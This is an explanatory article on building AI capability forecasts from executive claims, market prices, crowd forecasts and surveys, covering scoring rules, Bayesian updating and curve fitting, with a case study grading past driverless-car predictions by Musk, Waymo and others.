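# How to combine executive claims, market prices, crowd forecasts, demonstrations and benchmarks into one AI capability forecast

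## What a capability forecast is and how forecasts are scored

A capability forecast is a probability that an AI system will be able to do a stated thing by a stated date. For example, a forecast might give a 30% chance that a model can carry out a chemistry project without help by the end of 2028. Anyone whose plans depend on how soon an ability arrives needs such forecasts, but these probabilities can't be measured directly. They have to be estimated from executive claims, market prices, crowd forecasts, demonstrations and benchmarks, and much of this evidence rests on the same underlying facts.

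Company executives know about unreleased results, but they also have products to sell and investors to please. Market prices combine the opinions of people with money at stake, though thin trading and the exact wording of a contract can pull a price away from what traders believe. Forecasting platforms average the judgements of hundreds or thousands of volunteers, many of whom have read the same articles. Demonstrations show a system performing a task at least once, on an occasion its maker chose. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, give scores that anyone can plot over time, but a high score may not carry over to real work.

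In 2026 these sources disagreed by years about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely an AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, would arrive. On 3 September Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told reporters that he personally believed the company had already reached it, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A video released with the new model showed it formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while it also searched for food and booked a tennis court. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast of about 1,900 people on the forecasting platform Metaculus was that the first general AI system would arrive in November 2030. An undated list of prices on Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* put the chance at 15% before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues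 (2026), who extrapolate measured trends, wrote in November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed things down.

These people variously claim that the ability is already here, will arrive next year, or will arrive around 2030. They do partly disagree, but their dates also differ because they are forecasting different events.

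### Deadlines and resolution criteria

A forecast needs a probability as well as a date. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* covers a roadmap from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, with a "research intern" due by September 2026 and a fully autonomous researcher about a year and a half later. Early 2028 could be the point by which Pachocki thinks success is as likely as not, the point by which he thinks it is nearly certain, or the date he expects if everything goes well. A planner would act differently in each case.

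Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes an expert survey that avoided this problem. For each of 32 milestones, the researchers asked by what year there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it would have happened. They also asked for the chance that it would happen by 2026 and by 2036. Both kinds of question give a probability by a deadline, which makes forecasts comparable. The Metaculus median is one point on a curve of probability over time, and the platform's quartiles add two more, 25% by March 2028 and 75% by October 2036.

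A forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written rule that decides whether the event has happened. Longterm Wiki lists four criteria for the Metaculus question. One system must pass a very hard Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell it from a person), have the robotic skill to assemble a model car, average 90% on a broad academic exam with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. A system that could do all office work but couldn't assemble the model car would not meet the criteria. Metaculus also runs a question about a "weakly general" system, and its median forecast was September 2027, more than three years earlier than the median for the first question.

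The Solflare contract pays if OpenAI *announces* that it has attained AGI, with OpenAI as the source of verification, regardless of what its systems can do. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which a reporter asked Brockman whether his briefing was a formal declaration, and he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A trader who was right about the technology could still lose money because of that answer. Agreement between forecasts of different events can also be a coincidence. A straight line between the Metaculus quartile and median gives roughly 42% by the end of 2029, almost the same as the contract's 44%, although the Metaculus question does not depend on an OpenAI announcement.

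Some forecasts don't specify how they should be graded. The *State of AI Report*, an annual survey by the investor Nathan Benaich, closed its 2026 edition with the prediction "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody knows how to grade the prediction in a year's time. Lee contrasts it with LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people picked for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments). LEAP's organisers defined AGI as performing better than a top-10% expert at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast was 2050. Even careful grading can require judgement. Benaich graded his previous year's ten predictions as two hits, five partial hits and three misses, which is a 20% success rate if partial hits count for nothing and 70% if they count in full.

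Trend extrapolation has a similar problem, because the forecaster must decide which score counts as having the ability. The AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, long relied on the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The group's target was an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede that it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does.

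### Odds and the updating of a forecast

Once the event has a rule and a deadline, forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened in the past. For example, if researchers once listed 50 comparable abilities as the next to arrive, and ten of them arrived within two years, the base rate is 20%.

Forecasts are easier to update with odds than with probabilities. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1−p), so a probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or one to four. Suppose the chief executive of an AI company then says on stage that the ability will arrive within two years. How far this should move the forecast depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the executive would make the statement with probability 90% in the first case and 60%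 in the second, the ratio is 1.5. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio, or 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375, which is a probability of about 27%.

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375

Odds of 0.375 are a probability of 0.375/1.375, or 27%. The speaker's confidence on stage raised the probability by only seven percentage points, because speakers who turn out to be wrong sound confident nearly as often as speakers who turn out to be right.

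Next, outside testers give an early version a hard trial, and it passes. If the probability of a pass is 80% when the ability is coming and 20% when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 4, which raises the odds to 1.5 and the probability to 60%. With log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), each multiplication becomes an addition, so independent pieces of evidence can be summed. Here the base rate contributes −1.39, the speech 0.41 and the trial 1.39, for a total of 0.41.

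Independence matters here because adding both figures counts one fact twice if the executive's confidence came from an early look at the same trial. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, describe combining forecasts as updating in which each added forecast contributes some new information. A forecast that contributes no new information should therefore leave the total unchanged.

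### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The standard mark for a probability is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, total confidence in the wrong outcome scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. (Some authors sum over both outcomes, which doubles every figure.)

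Why square the gap instead of counting hits? Because a count of hits rewards exaggeration: a forecaster who believes 60% loses nothing by claiming 100%. Under the Brier score exaggeration costs something. If the true chance is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. The same is true of the logarithmic score, which is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is again better. The two scores treat near-certain forecasts differently, as a hypothetical example with two forecasters shows.

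| | Happened? | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event A | yes | 50% | 98% |
| Event B | no | 50% | 2% |
| Event C | yes | 30% | 2% |
| Mean Brier score | | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Mean logarithmic score | | 0.86 | 1.32 |

The bold forecaster does slightly better on the Brier score but much worse on the logarithmic score, entirely because of the 2% given to event C. A Brier score can't exceed 1, which limits the damage from one bad forecast. A logarithmic score has no upper limit, and a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. The logarithmic score is probably the better choice for someone whose worst outcome is being unprepared for an ability that was thought impossible.

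Real scores are usually much lower than these. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives 0.0952 for the human crowd on a set of 177 Metaculus questions, and 0.111 for the median superforecaster on ForecastBench, a standing test of forecasting skill. The two groups answered different questions, and easy questions produce low scores, so these figures don't show that the crowd forecast better than the superforecasters. If every event on a list has a 5% chance, a person who writes "5%" for each one will average under 0.05 without knowing anything specific about any of them.

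That person would also be perfectly calibrated. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur, so about 70% of the events a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely should happen. Calibration is worth having, but a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing very little.

### What a single hit or miss is worth

If event C in the table had not happened, the bold forecaster would have done nearly perfectly on both scores, so whether this person looked skilled or reckless depended on a single event.

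Scoring more events helps distinguish forecasters more slowly than most people expect. Suppose every event has a 70% chance, and one forecaster always says 70% while another always says 60%. Their average Brier scores will settle at 0.21 and 0.22. On any single event, the better forecaster's score is either 0.07 better or 0.13 worse than the other's, and these swings are much larger than the true average difference of 0.01. It takes about 340 independent events before the expected difference is twice its standard error. AI milestones would require more, because they are not independent: one year of fast progress brings many of them forward together.

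Nobody in AI has a public record of that length. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked one as a hit, the gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. If each prediction had an even chance of being right, the probability of one hit or fewer would be 19%. If each had a 5% chance, the probability of at least one hit would be 23%. The four misses belong to four different people, Geoffrey Hinton, Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, which leaves a sample of one for each. The site also picks the most prominent predictions, which creates a selection effect (a distortion from seeing only some cases) that probably favours extreme claims.

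### Bias, noise and missing information

A poor score can have several causes, and they call for different repairs. Imagine a long list of events, half with a 30% chance and half with a 70% chance. A forecaster who can tell which is which, and says so, averages 0.21. Here are three worse forecasters:

- The optimist can tell them apart but adds 20 points to everything, stating 50% and 90%. This is bias, a steady lean.
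- The erratic forecaster can tell them apart but lands 20 points too high or too low at random. This is noise.
- The uninformed forecaster cannot tell them apart and says 50% every time. Here the trouble is missing information, and the calibration is perfect.

All three forecasters average exactly 0.25, so the score alone does not distinguish them. Anyone who has measured the optimist's bias can subtract it and remove the full 0.04 it adds to the score. Averaging four equally erratic forecasters with independent errors cuts the amount noise adds from 0.04 to 0.01, but averaging optimists with the same bias does not lower their score, however many there are. The uninformed forecaster needs to learn more or be combined with a better-informed colleague. This is why Petropoulos and colleagues value combinations whose members use diverse methods, so that their errors are not highly correlated.

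Correcting bias can improve a forecaster's score as much as better reasoning can. In the comparison on 177 questions, a language model scored 0.0999 and the crowd scored 0.0952, where lower is better. Platt scaling, which fits a linear adjustment to the log odds of the stated probabilities, improved the model's score to 0.0934, ahead of the crowd. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes the objection that nobody adjusted the crowd's forecasts in the same way. A lead of 0.0018 on 177 questions is also very weak evidence that the adjusted model forecasts better than the crowd.

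It is harder to tell which error is affecting a live forecast. The median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030 in early 2025. By late October 2025 it was June 2033, according to a listing on a related question page by Anthony (2020), and in 2026 it moved back to November 2030. Individual forecasts also shift. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months. Such swings could be noise, or they could equally be a good forecaster's response to news. Until the events resolve, we can't tell which from the movements alone.

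### The SAE levels of driving automation

Driverless cars offer the richest record of dated predictions about a machine ability whose deadlines have passed. The people who made these predictions and the people who graded them often use a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 0, a human does all the driving. At Level 1, the car handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both while a human supervises throughout. A Level 3 car drives itself under limited conditions, with a human ready to take over when it signals. A Level 4 car needs no human on standby but must stay within a defined area and set of conditions. A Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere a competent person could drive. The levels describe who is responsible for what, not how safe or skilled the car is. They matter for scoring because a few taxis in one suburb could make "self-driving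 cars by 2020" true at Level 4 but not at Level 5.

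## Making different sources answer the same question

In December 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI system was 15 April 2030, meaning a 50% chance by that day. The Solflare price implied a 44% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2030. These forecasts are about different events, so their average, 47%, doesn't estimate the probability of either one.

Before averaging such figures, a forecaster has to convert each one into a probability of the same event by the same date. Adjusting the dates is mostly arithmetic, but matching the events is harder because a change of wording can move a forecast by decades.

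### What each source means by AGI

OpenAI defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", as worded in Kagi News' *OpenAI AGI claim intensifies AI safety debate* (2026). The definition comes from the company's 2018 charter, and 吴 (2026) points out in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that it does not require consciousness or humanlike thought. Google DeepMind instead grades systems on five levels of performance and generality, while Anthropic prefers to talk about "powerful AI" and ties the idea to risk.

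When company leaders say that AGI has arrived, they may not have any of these definitions in mind. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in September 2026 that "AGI has arrived", three days after Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI once had a commercial reason to settle the matter, because a clause in its agreement with Microsoft depended on AGI. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a fixed term has since replaced that clause. Some researchers date AGI much earlier than Brockman does. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google tells Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that "we got AGI when we started to have language", meaning the first large language models.

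The four-part Metaculus question is much more specific. The model car in its robotics test is a 1:8 Ferrari, and a single unified system has to pass all four tests, so a chatbot plus a separate assembly robot wouldn't count. But the question can also resolve without a demonstration, through either a confident and credible statement by the developers or a majority vote of a committee of the question's author and two AI experts.

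*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls this definition too strict, because robotics lags behind other abilities, and too lax, because it includes nothing about long projects or new scientific ideas. A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Surveys of researchers use different thresholds. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". That is a much higher bar than OpenAI's, which requires only "most" work. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes an earlier survey with a threshold between the two, which required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The difference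 between 90% and every task matters because the last 10% could easily take longer to automate than the first 90%.

### The gap between "all tasks" and "all occupations"

Grace and colleagues also measured how much wording matters. They asked one group of respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked another group the same about every *occupation*, which they called "full automation of labor". The combined forecast for all tasks was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For all occupations, it was 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116.

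That is a gap of 69 years at the 50% mark. There should be no such delay, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had already found this kind of gap in 2016, when respondents gave even odds of full automation within 122 years.

| Survey year | All tasks, 50% by | All occupations, 50% by |
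|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Nobody knows why the questions about tasks and occupations got different answers, but Grace and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have made people more cautious. The word "occupations" may have made some people think of physical work when "tasks" had not. Some may have answered about adoption, although the question asked about feasibility. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents might have been thinking of jobs such as the priesthood, which people may want a human to do, although the survey told them to ignore any job in which being human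 is itself an advantage.

The 69-year gap between 2047 and 2116 reflects all the differences in how the questions were asked, including their order, rather than a single word. For someone combining forecasts, the size of the gap matters more than its cause, because an analyst quoting "the AI researchers' forecast" could choose either date from the same survey.

### A bridge from one event to another

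Suppose a source forecasts event A, but the planner cares about event B. The rule of total probability connects them:

P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A)

Here P(B | A) is the probability of B if A happens, and P(B | not A) is the probability of B if A doesn't. All the terms must use the same deadline.

For example, let A be "a system meets the Metaculus criteria by 2030" and let B be "an AI can do most remote jobs by 2030". Take P(A) to be 33%, a figure derived below. A system that met the criteria would probably be good at remote work, but 80,000 Hours gives reasons it might not be, so suppose P(B | A) is 80%. If no system meets the criteria, the model car task may be the only obstacle, so P(B | not A) should be well above zero, say 25%.

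P(B) = 0.80 × 0.33 + 0.25 × 0.67 = 0.26 + 0.17 = 0.43

The 33% forecast of A has become a 43% forecast of B, which is what the planner wanted to know. Both conditional probabilities are judgements, and P(B | not A) matters more here because "not A" is more likely than A. If P(B | not A) were 10%, the forecast for B would be 33%, and at 40% it would be 53%. That's a wide range, but a planner who uses the 33% unchanged is also making an unstated assumption about these probabilities.

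The formula can also reveal inconsistent forecasts. Let A be "all tasks by 2047", which the surveyed researchers gave 50%, and let B be "all occupations by 2047". 80,000 Hours reads the survey as giving a 20% chance of all occupations by 2079, so the chance of B must be lower. Even if B could happen only through A, P(B | A) could be no more than 0.20/0.50, or 40%. Someone who held both forecasts would have to believe that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would probably still be unable to do every job. It's hard to see how that could be right. The survey's two answers shouldn't be averaged as though they were independent evidence about the same event.

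### From dates to probabilities

After settling on one event, the forecaster can convert every source to the same deadline. According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters in February 2026 gave a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. To get the chance by 2030, the forecaster has to draw a curve through those two points.

A common choice is the lognormal curve, which assumes that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a normal distribution. It allows for a long tail of late dates and gives no probability to dates in the past. Counting from 2026, the median wait is 7 years and the lower quartile is 3 years. In a normal distribution the lower quartile lies 0.6745 standard deviations below the median, which gives the spread, sigma:

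σ = (ln 7 − ln 3) / 0.6745 = 1.26

By 2030 the wait is 4 years. With Φ for the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given point,

P(by 2030) = Φ((ln 4 − ln 7) / 1.26) = Φ(−0.45) ≈ 33%

The exponential curve is simpler. It needs only the median, and it assumes that if the event hasn't happened yet, its chance of happening in the next year is always the same. With a median of seven years, the probability that it happens within t years is P = 1 − 2^(−t/7). This also gives 33% for 2030, but the two curves differ for other years.

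| | By 2027 | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 6% | 33% | 71% | 88% |
| Exponential | 9% | 33% | 75% | 95% |

The agreement in 2030 is a coincidence. An exponential curve with a median of 7 years has its lower quartile at 2.9 years, almost exactly where the forecasters put theirs. If the forecasters had given 25% by 2031 instead, the lognormal estimate for 2030 would fall to 13%, while the exponential estimate would stay at 33% because it doesn't depend on the quartile.

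An older set of forecasts gives a small test of which curve fits better. In October 2025, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) showed a lower quartile of October 2028, a median of June 2033 and an upper quartile of June 2045. A lognormal curve through the first two dates puts the upper quartile in mid-2045, within weeks of the listed date. An exponential curve through the median alone puts it in early 2041. One listing can't settle which curve is better, but when a source gives two quantiles, there is little reason to use only one.

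Small ambiguities about dates matter too. "By 2030" could mean by the start or the end of that year, and on the lognormal curve the extra year raises the probability from 33% to 39%. Ranges are more ambiguous, because an executive who says "two to five years" might mean that the range holds half the probability or nearly all of it, say 90%. If the rest is split evenly on both sides, the chance of arrival within two years is 25% in the first case and 5% in the second.

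Old forecasts also need adjusting for the time that has passed. A lognormal curve through the 2023 survey's two dates for all tasks, counted from 2023, gives a 19% chance by 2030. About 7 percentage points of that fall before 2026, and the event did not happen in those years. Removing them and rescaling the rest gives (0.19 − 0.07)/(1 − 0.07), or 13%. The probability for all occupations by 2030 must be below 10%, since the survey's forecast doesn't reach 10% until 2037.

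Even the form of the question changes the answer. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents for the year the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half for the probability after a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. The first group's 50% point for all tasks was 17 years away, and the second group's was 34. The published 2047 gives the two forms equal weight because nobody knows which is more accurate. A market price gives the probability of an event by a set date, as the second form does, so some of its disagreement with a survey's median date could come from the form alone, and fitting a curve can't correct for that.

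### Whether Waymo's cars drive themselves

A vague definition can leave a forecast in dispute even after the technology is in use. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who built humanoid robots at MIT, predicted in 2018 that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032. Waymo, Google's sister company, now sells rides in several cities in cars with nobody at the wheel, which appears to prove him wrong. But in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) doesn't count the service as the technology that companies promised, because the cars can call on remote staff when they get stuck, which he writes is "not what level 4 promises".

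Brooks's best evidence is a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. They met more than 7,000 dark signals that day, the requests piled up, and stationary cars blocked intersections. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (mid-2026), Brooks counted three groups of people behind the service: agents who talk to passengers, staff who send the cars commands, and gig workers who do tasks such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

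Waymo replies that its staff give advice and the car does the driving. In letters to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo and Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, both said that the vehicle stays in control and can reject a suggestion. Waymo added that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. The revised SAE (2021) standard, which defines the levels of driving automation, supports Waymo's position. It classes a vehicle that a remote person drives as Level 3, and one that receives instructions but carries out the manoeuvre itself as Level 4. According to the French transport directorate DGITM (2024), European Union rules make the same distinction, allowing a remote operator to step in but not to drive.

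Brooks reports a belief that people help Waymo's cars every few miles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says there are about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles that drive over four million miles a week. That is roughly 340 miles for each hour an agent works, so the agents can't be driving the cars. But these figures don't show that help is rare. Agents could answer a request every four miles if each took about 40 seconds, and Waymo describes the typical exchange as lasting only seconds.

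The self-driving car companies could settle this by disclosing how often their staff intervene, but all seven that Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked refused, according to its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report also cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information, so a car's ability to reject bad advice doesn't always prevent mistakes.

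Waymo is probably right about who is driving. Brooks is right that many people in 2018 expected cars that wouldn't need to ask humans for help, but he has since loosened his own rule. For a prediction about 50 cities, he now accepts services with remote help, though not cars with a safety driver in a front seat. A forecast that resolves when no human drives would count Waymo as a success today, while one that requires fewer than one human input per thousand miles can't resolve until the companies publish how often humans give input. Forecasts about general AI have the same problem when they use the word "unaided", as both of the survey's definitions do, without stating how much help is too much.

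## What was predicted about driverless cars and what happened

In the 2010s, executives, forecasting platforms and a well-known sceptic predicted dates for driverless cars, and most of those dates have passed. The predictions are hard to grade because only one form of the technology has arrived. Since October 2020, anyone in part of the Phoenix area has been able to hail a taxi with nobody at the wheel, which is Level 4 on the SAE scale, but nobody yet sells a Level 5 car.

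### Waymo, Cruise and Tesla up to December 2026

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009. It carried invited passengers around Phoenix from 2017, opened a paid service there in December 2018 with safety drivers still in the cars, and opened rides without safety drivers to the general public in October 2020. It then grew slowly for some years. By May 2024 it was giving 50,000 paid rides a week in Phoenix, San Francisco and part of Los Angeles. Fortune (2024) was by then describing Uber's self-driving car as a wreck and Apple as careening towards the exit.

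Growth then sped up. FutureSearch's *What will Waymo or Alphabet report as the weekly paid ride figure* collects the company's announcements of 250,000 rides a week in April 2025, more than 400,000 in February 2026 and 500,000 in late March. The official figure has hardly changed since, and a spokesperson still said "over half a million" on 17 November. Weekly driverless miles rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter to 6 million in late November, so the actual number of rides has probably risen too.

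Sources disagree even on how many cities Waymo serves. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, put the total at 14 in September 2026, when Waymo started offering driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Two months later, Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counted 13 operating areas, while Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counted 15 metropolitan areas. It is also unclear when a city counts as open. In September, Waymo admitted riders gradually from a long list of sign-ups, and its *From the road* (2026) gives 14 October as the date when San Diego and Tampa opened to anyone with the app. A forecast of "ten cities by the end of 2026" comes true on all of these counts, but a forecast of 14 might not.

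The service also has limits that human taxi drivers don't. On 11 November California's motor vehicle department barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, after several had driven into construction zones. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban* (2026) reports that the company then stopped freeway rides everywhere. Waymo had offered them in only five of its service areas.

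General Motors' taxi company, Cruise, opened driverless rides to the public in San Francisco in 2022. In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which dragged her about 20 feet, and California suspended the company's permits. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

Tesla's taxi service started in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. Electrek reports that Tesla drove no unsupervised taxi miles before 2026. In July 2026 a Tesla executive put the total at 380,000, while Waymo had reported 220 million driverless miles by March, according to Smart Cities Dive. By early December Tesla was running taxis with no employee on board in eight metropolitan areas of Texas and Florida, but it still used safety drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area.

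Tesla's latest mileage figure is hard to interpret. On 2 December the company announced 10 million "autonomous" miles, but it didn't say whether they included supervised rides or testing, as Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Its unsupervised total in late October was about 3.3 million. To add the other 6.7 million in six weeks, each of the roughly 1,300 cars in the fleet would have had to drive about 120 miles a day. A busy taxi can do that, so all 10 million miles could have been unsupervised, but these figures can't confirm it.

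### Elon Musk's predictions since 2013

Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has often predicted self-driving Teslas. An online list of his statements from September 2013 to January 2026 has 37 entries, counting each part of a two-part statement separately. By early December 2026, 33 of the deadlines had passed.

| Outcome | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 2 | A car drives itself from the factory to a buyer's home by 28 June 2025; production of the Cybercab, a two-seat taxi, starts in April 2026 |
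| Partly met | 3 | An unsupervised paid service opens in Austin in June 2025 (it opened on time, with a safety monitor in each car) |
| Missed | 28 | A drive from Los Angeles to New York without a touch of the controls by the end of 2017; over a million robotaxis in 2020 |

That is a success rate of 6%, or 15% if the partial hits count in full. Musk rarely gave probabilities, but he often sounded almost certain. In February 2019 he said that a Tesla would take its owner from a parking lot to any destination without intervention that year, and added, "That is not a question mark." If we treat each prediction as 90% confident, his average Brier score over the 30 clear hits and misses would be 0.76. Saying 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

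The two predictions that Musk met had deadlines less than four months away, and each was about a single step that Tesla could schedule. He met none of his longer-range predictions in full.

The 28 misses are not independent, though. Four concern the same kind of trip, a car crossing the United States by itself, and most of the others renew a promise of full autonomy that had failed the year before. The list is better evidence that one man held the same mistaken belief for a decade than that executives are wrong 28 times out of 33. Some misses were also much narrower than others. In October 2024 Musk expected unsupervised driving in Texas and California during 2025. Tesla's taxis began driving unsupervised in Texas in January 2026, only weeks late, but had not done so in California by December.

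The predictions were further off on scale. Musk said in July 2025 that Tesla's robotaxis would probably reach half of the US population by the end of that year. A year later, according to The Standard's *Teslas once bullish tone on robotaxis shifts*, Tesla had reached only a handful of cities, often just their outlying areas. Texas listed 1,958 Teslas as authorised for driverless use on 4 December 2026, about one five-hundredth of the million that Musk had promised for 2020. Not all of the authorised cars were necessarily carrying passengers.

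Four predictions have a deadline of the end of December 2026. One was that Tesla would be producing the Cybercab during the year, and it is, in limited numbers. The other three look certain to fail, including the prediction that "millions" of fully autonomous Teslas would be on the road in the second half of 2026.

### Promises from carmakers, Lyft and Waymo

Musk was unusually persistent, but other companies made similar promises.

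| Company and year of promise | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nissan, 2013 | Several affordable self-driving models by 2020 | Hands-off motorway driving from 2019, with the driver watching the road (Level 2) |
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a taxi service in 2021 | No driverless service; Argo AI, which was developing Ford's system, closed in 2022 |
| BMW, 2016 | Fully automated driving in a production car by 2021 | A new electric model with Level 2 features in 2021; Level 3 on one model from 2024 |
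| Lyft, 2016 | Most of its rides in self-driving cars by 2021 | Sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| Baidu, 2017 | Fully autonomous driving on highways and city roads by 2020 | Public taxi rides with safety drivers in 2020; commercial rides with nobody at the wheel from 2022 |
| GM, 2017 | A driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019 | Cruise opened one in San Francisco in 2022 |

All six companies' predictions were wrong, some by more than others. GM and Baidu eventually built what they had predicted, two or three years late. Ford and Lyft gave up on building the technology themselves.

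Waymo's leaders are a more interesting test because their company succeeded. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said in September 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. Five years later Waymo had invited passengers to ride in cars with safety drivers, which arguably fulfils the prediction. If "experience" means a car with no driver that anyone can hail, his date was three years too early. Chris Urmson, who ran the project, said in a 2015 talk that his elder son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that his team was committed to making sure he wouldn't need one. That implied a date of autumn 2019. Waymo opened its public service in Phoenix a year later, and families in California had to wait several years longer.

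Waymo's forecasts of scale were much less accurate. In March 2018 John Krafcik, then its chief executive, announced a plan for up to 20,000 electric Jaguars by about 2022, enough for a million trips on a typical day. In November 2026 Waymo had about 4,500 vehicles, judging by its recall filings, and its half a million trips a week come to about 71,000 a day. Krafcik's plan is hard to call false because he said "up to", but anyone who used it as a forecast would have expected 14 times as many rides four years sooner.

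Waymo's recent record is mixed. According to Brooks, it served five major cities in 2025 and said it would double that in 2026. It did so with months to spare. It also set a target of a million paid trips a week by the end of 2026, which FutureSearch considers highly improbable. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, relays a report that the company wanted 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, but it was well short of that in November. People who run a working service still seem too optimistic about how fast it will grow, even when they predict the number of cities correctly.

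### What the forecasting crowds expected

zavaindar (2015) posted the question *Fully autonomous self-driving cars by 2018?* on Metaculus on the last day of 2015. When forecasting closed two months later, 198 people had taken part and the community forecast was 35%. The question resolved "no", giving the forecast a Brier score of 0.35² = 0.1225. A 50% forecast would have scored worse, and repeating what Musk was saying at the time would have scored much worse. But a single "no" can't show that 35% was too high, since events with a 35% chance fail to happen about two times in three.

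The later Metaculus forecasts look almost perfect. The crowd gave a 1% chance to each of three events: a Tesla demonstrating full autonomy before the end of 2021 (tdevassal, 2021, *Will a Tesla car demonstrate fully autonomous capability*), driverless cars being commercially available in Las Vegas by May 2024 (Barnett, 2020, *Longbets series*), and self-driving taxis being available from Oakland to San Francisco at rush hour (Metaculus, 2022, *On January 1, 2024, will an ordinary person be able to take*). All three questions resolved "no", so each forecast has a Brier score of 0.0001.

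These scores deserve little weight. The Tesla question closed two months before its deadline, the Oakland question one day before, and the Las Vegas question on the deadline. By then, anyone following the news closely could also have forecast 1%. A fair comparison between a crowd and an executive requires the crowd's forecast from the day the executive spoke, not its last forecast before the outcome was known.

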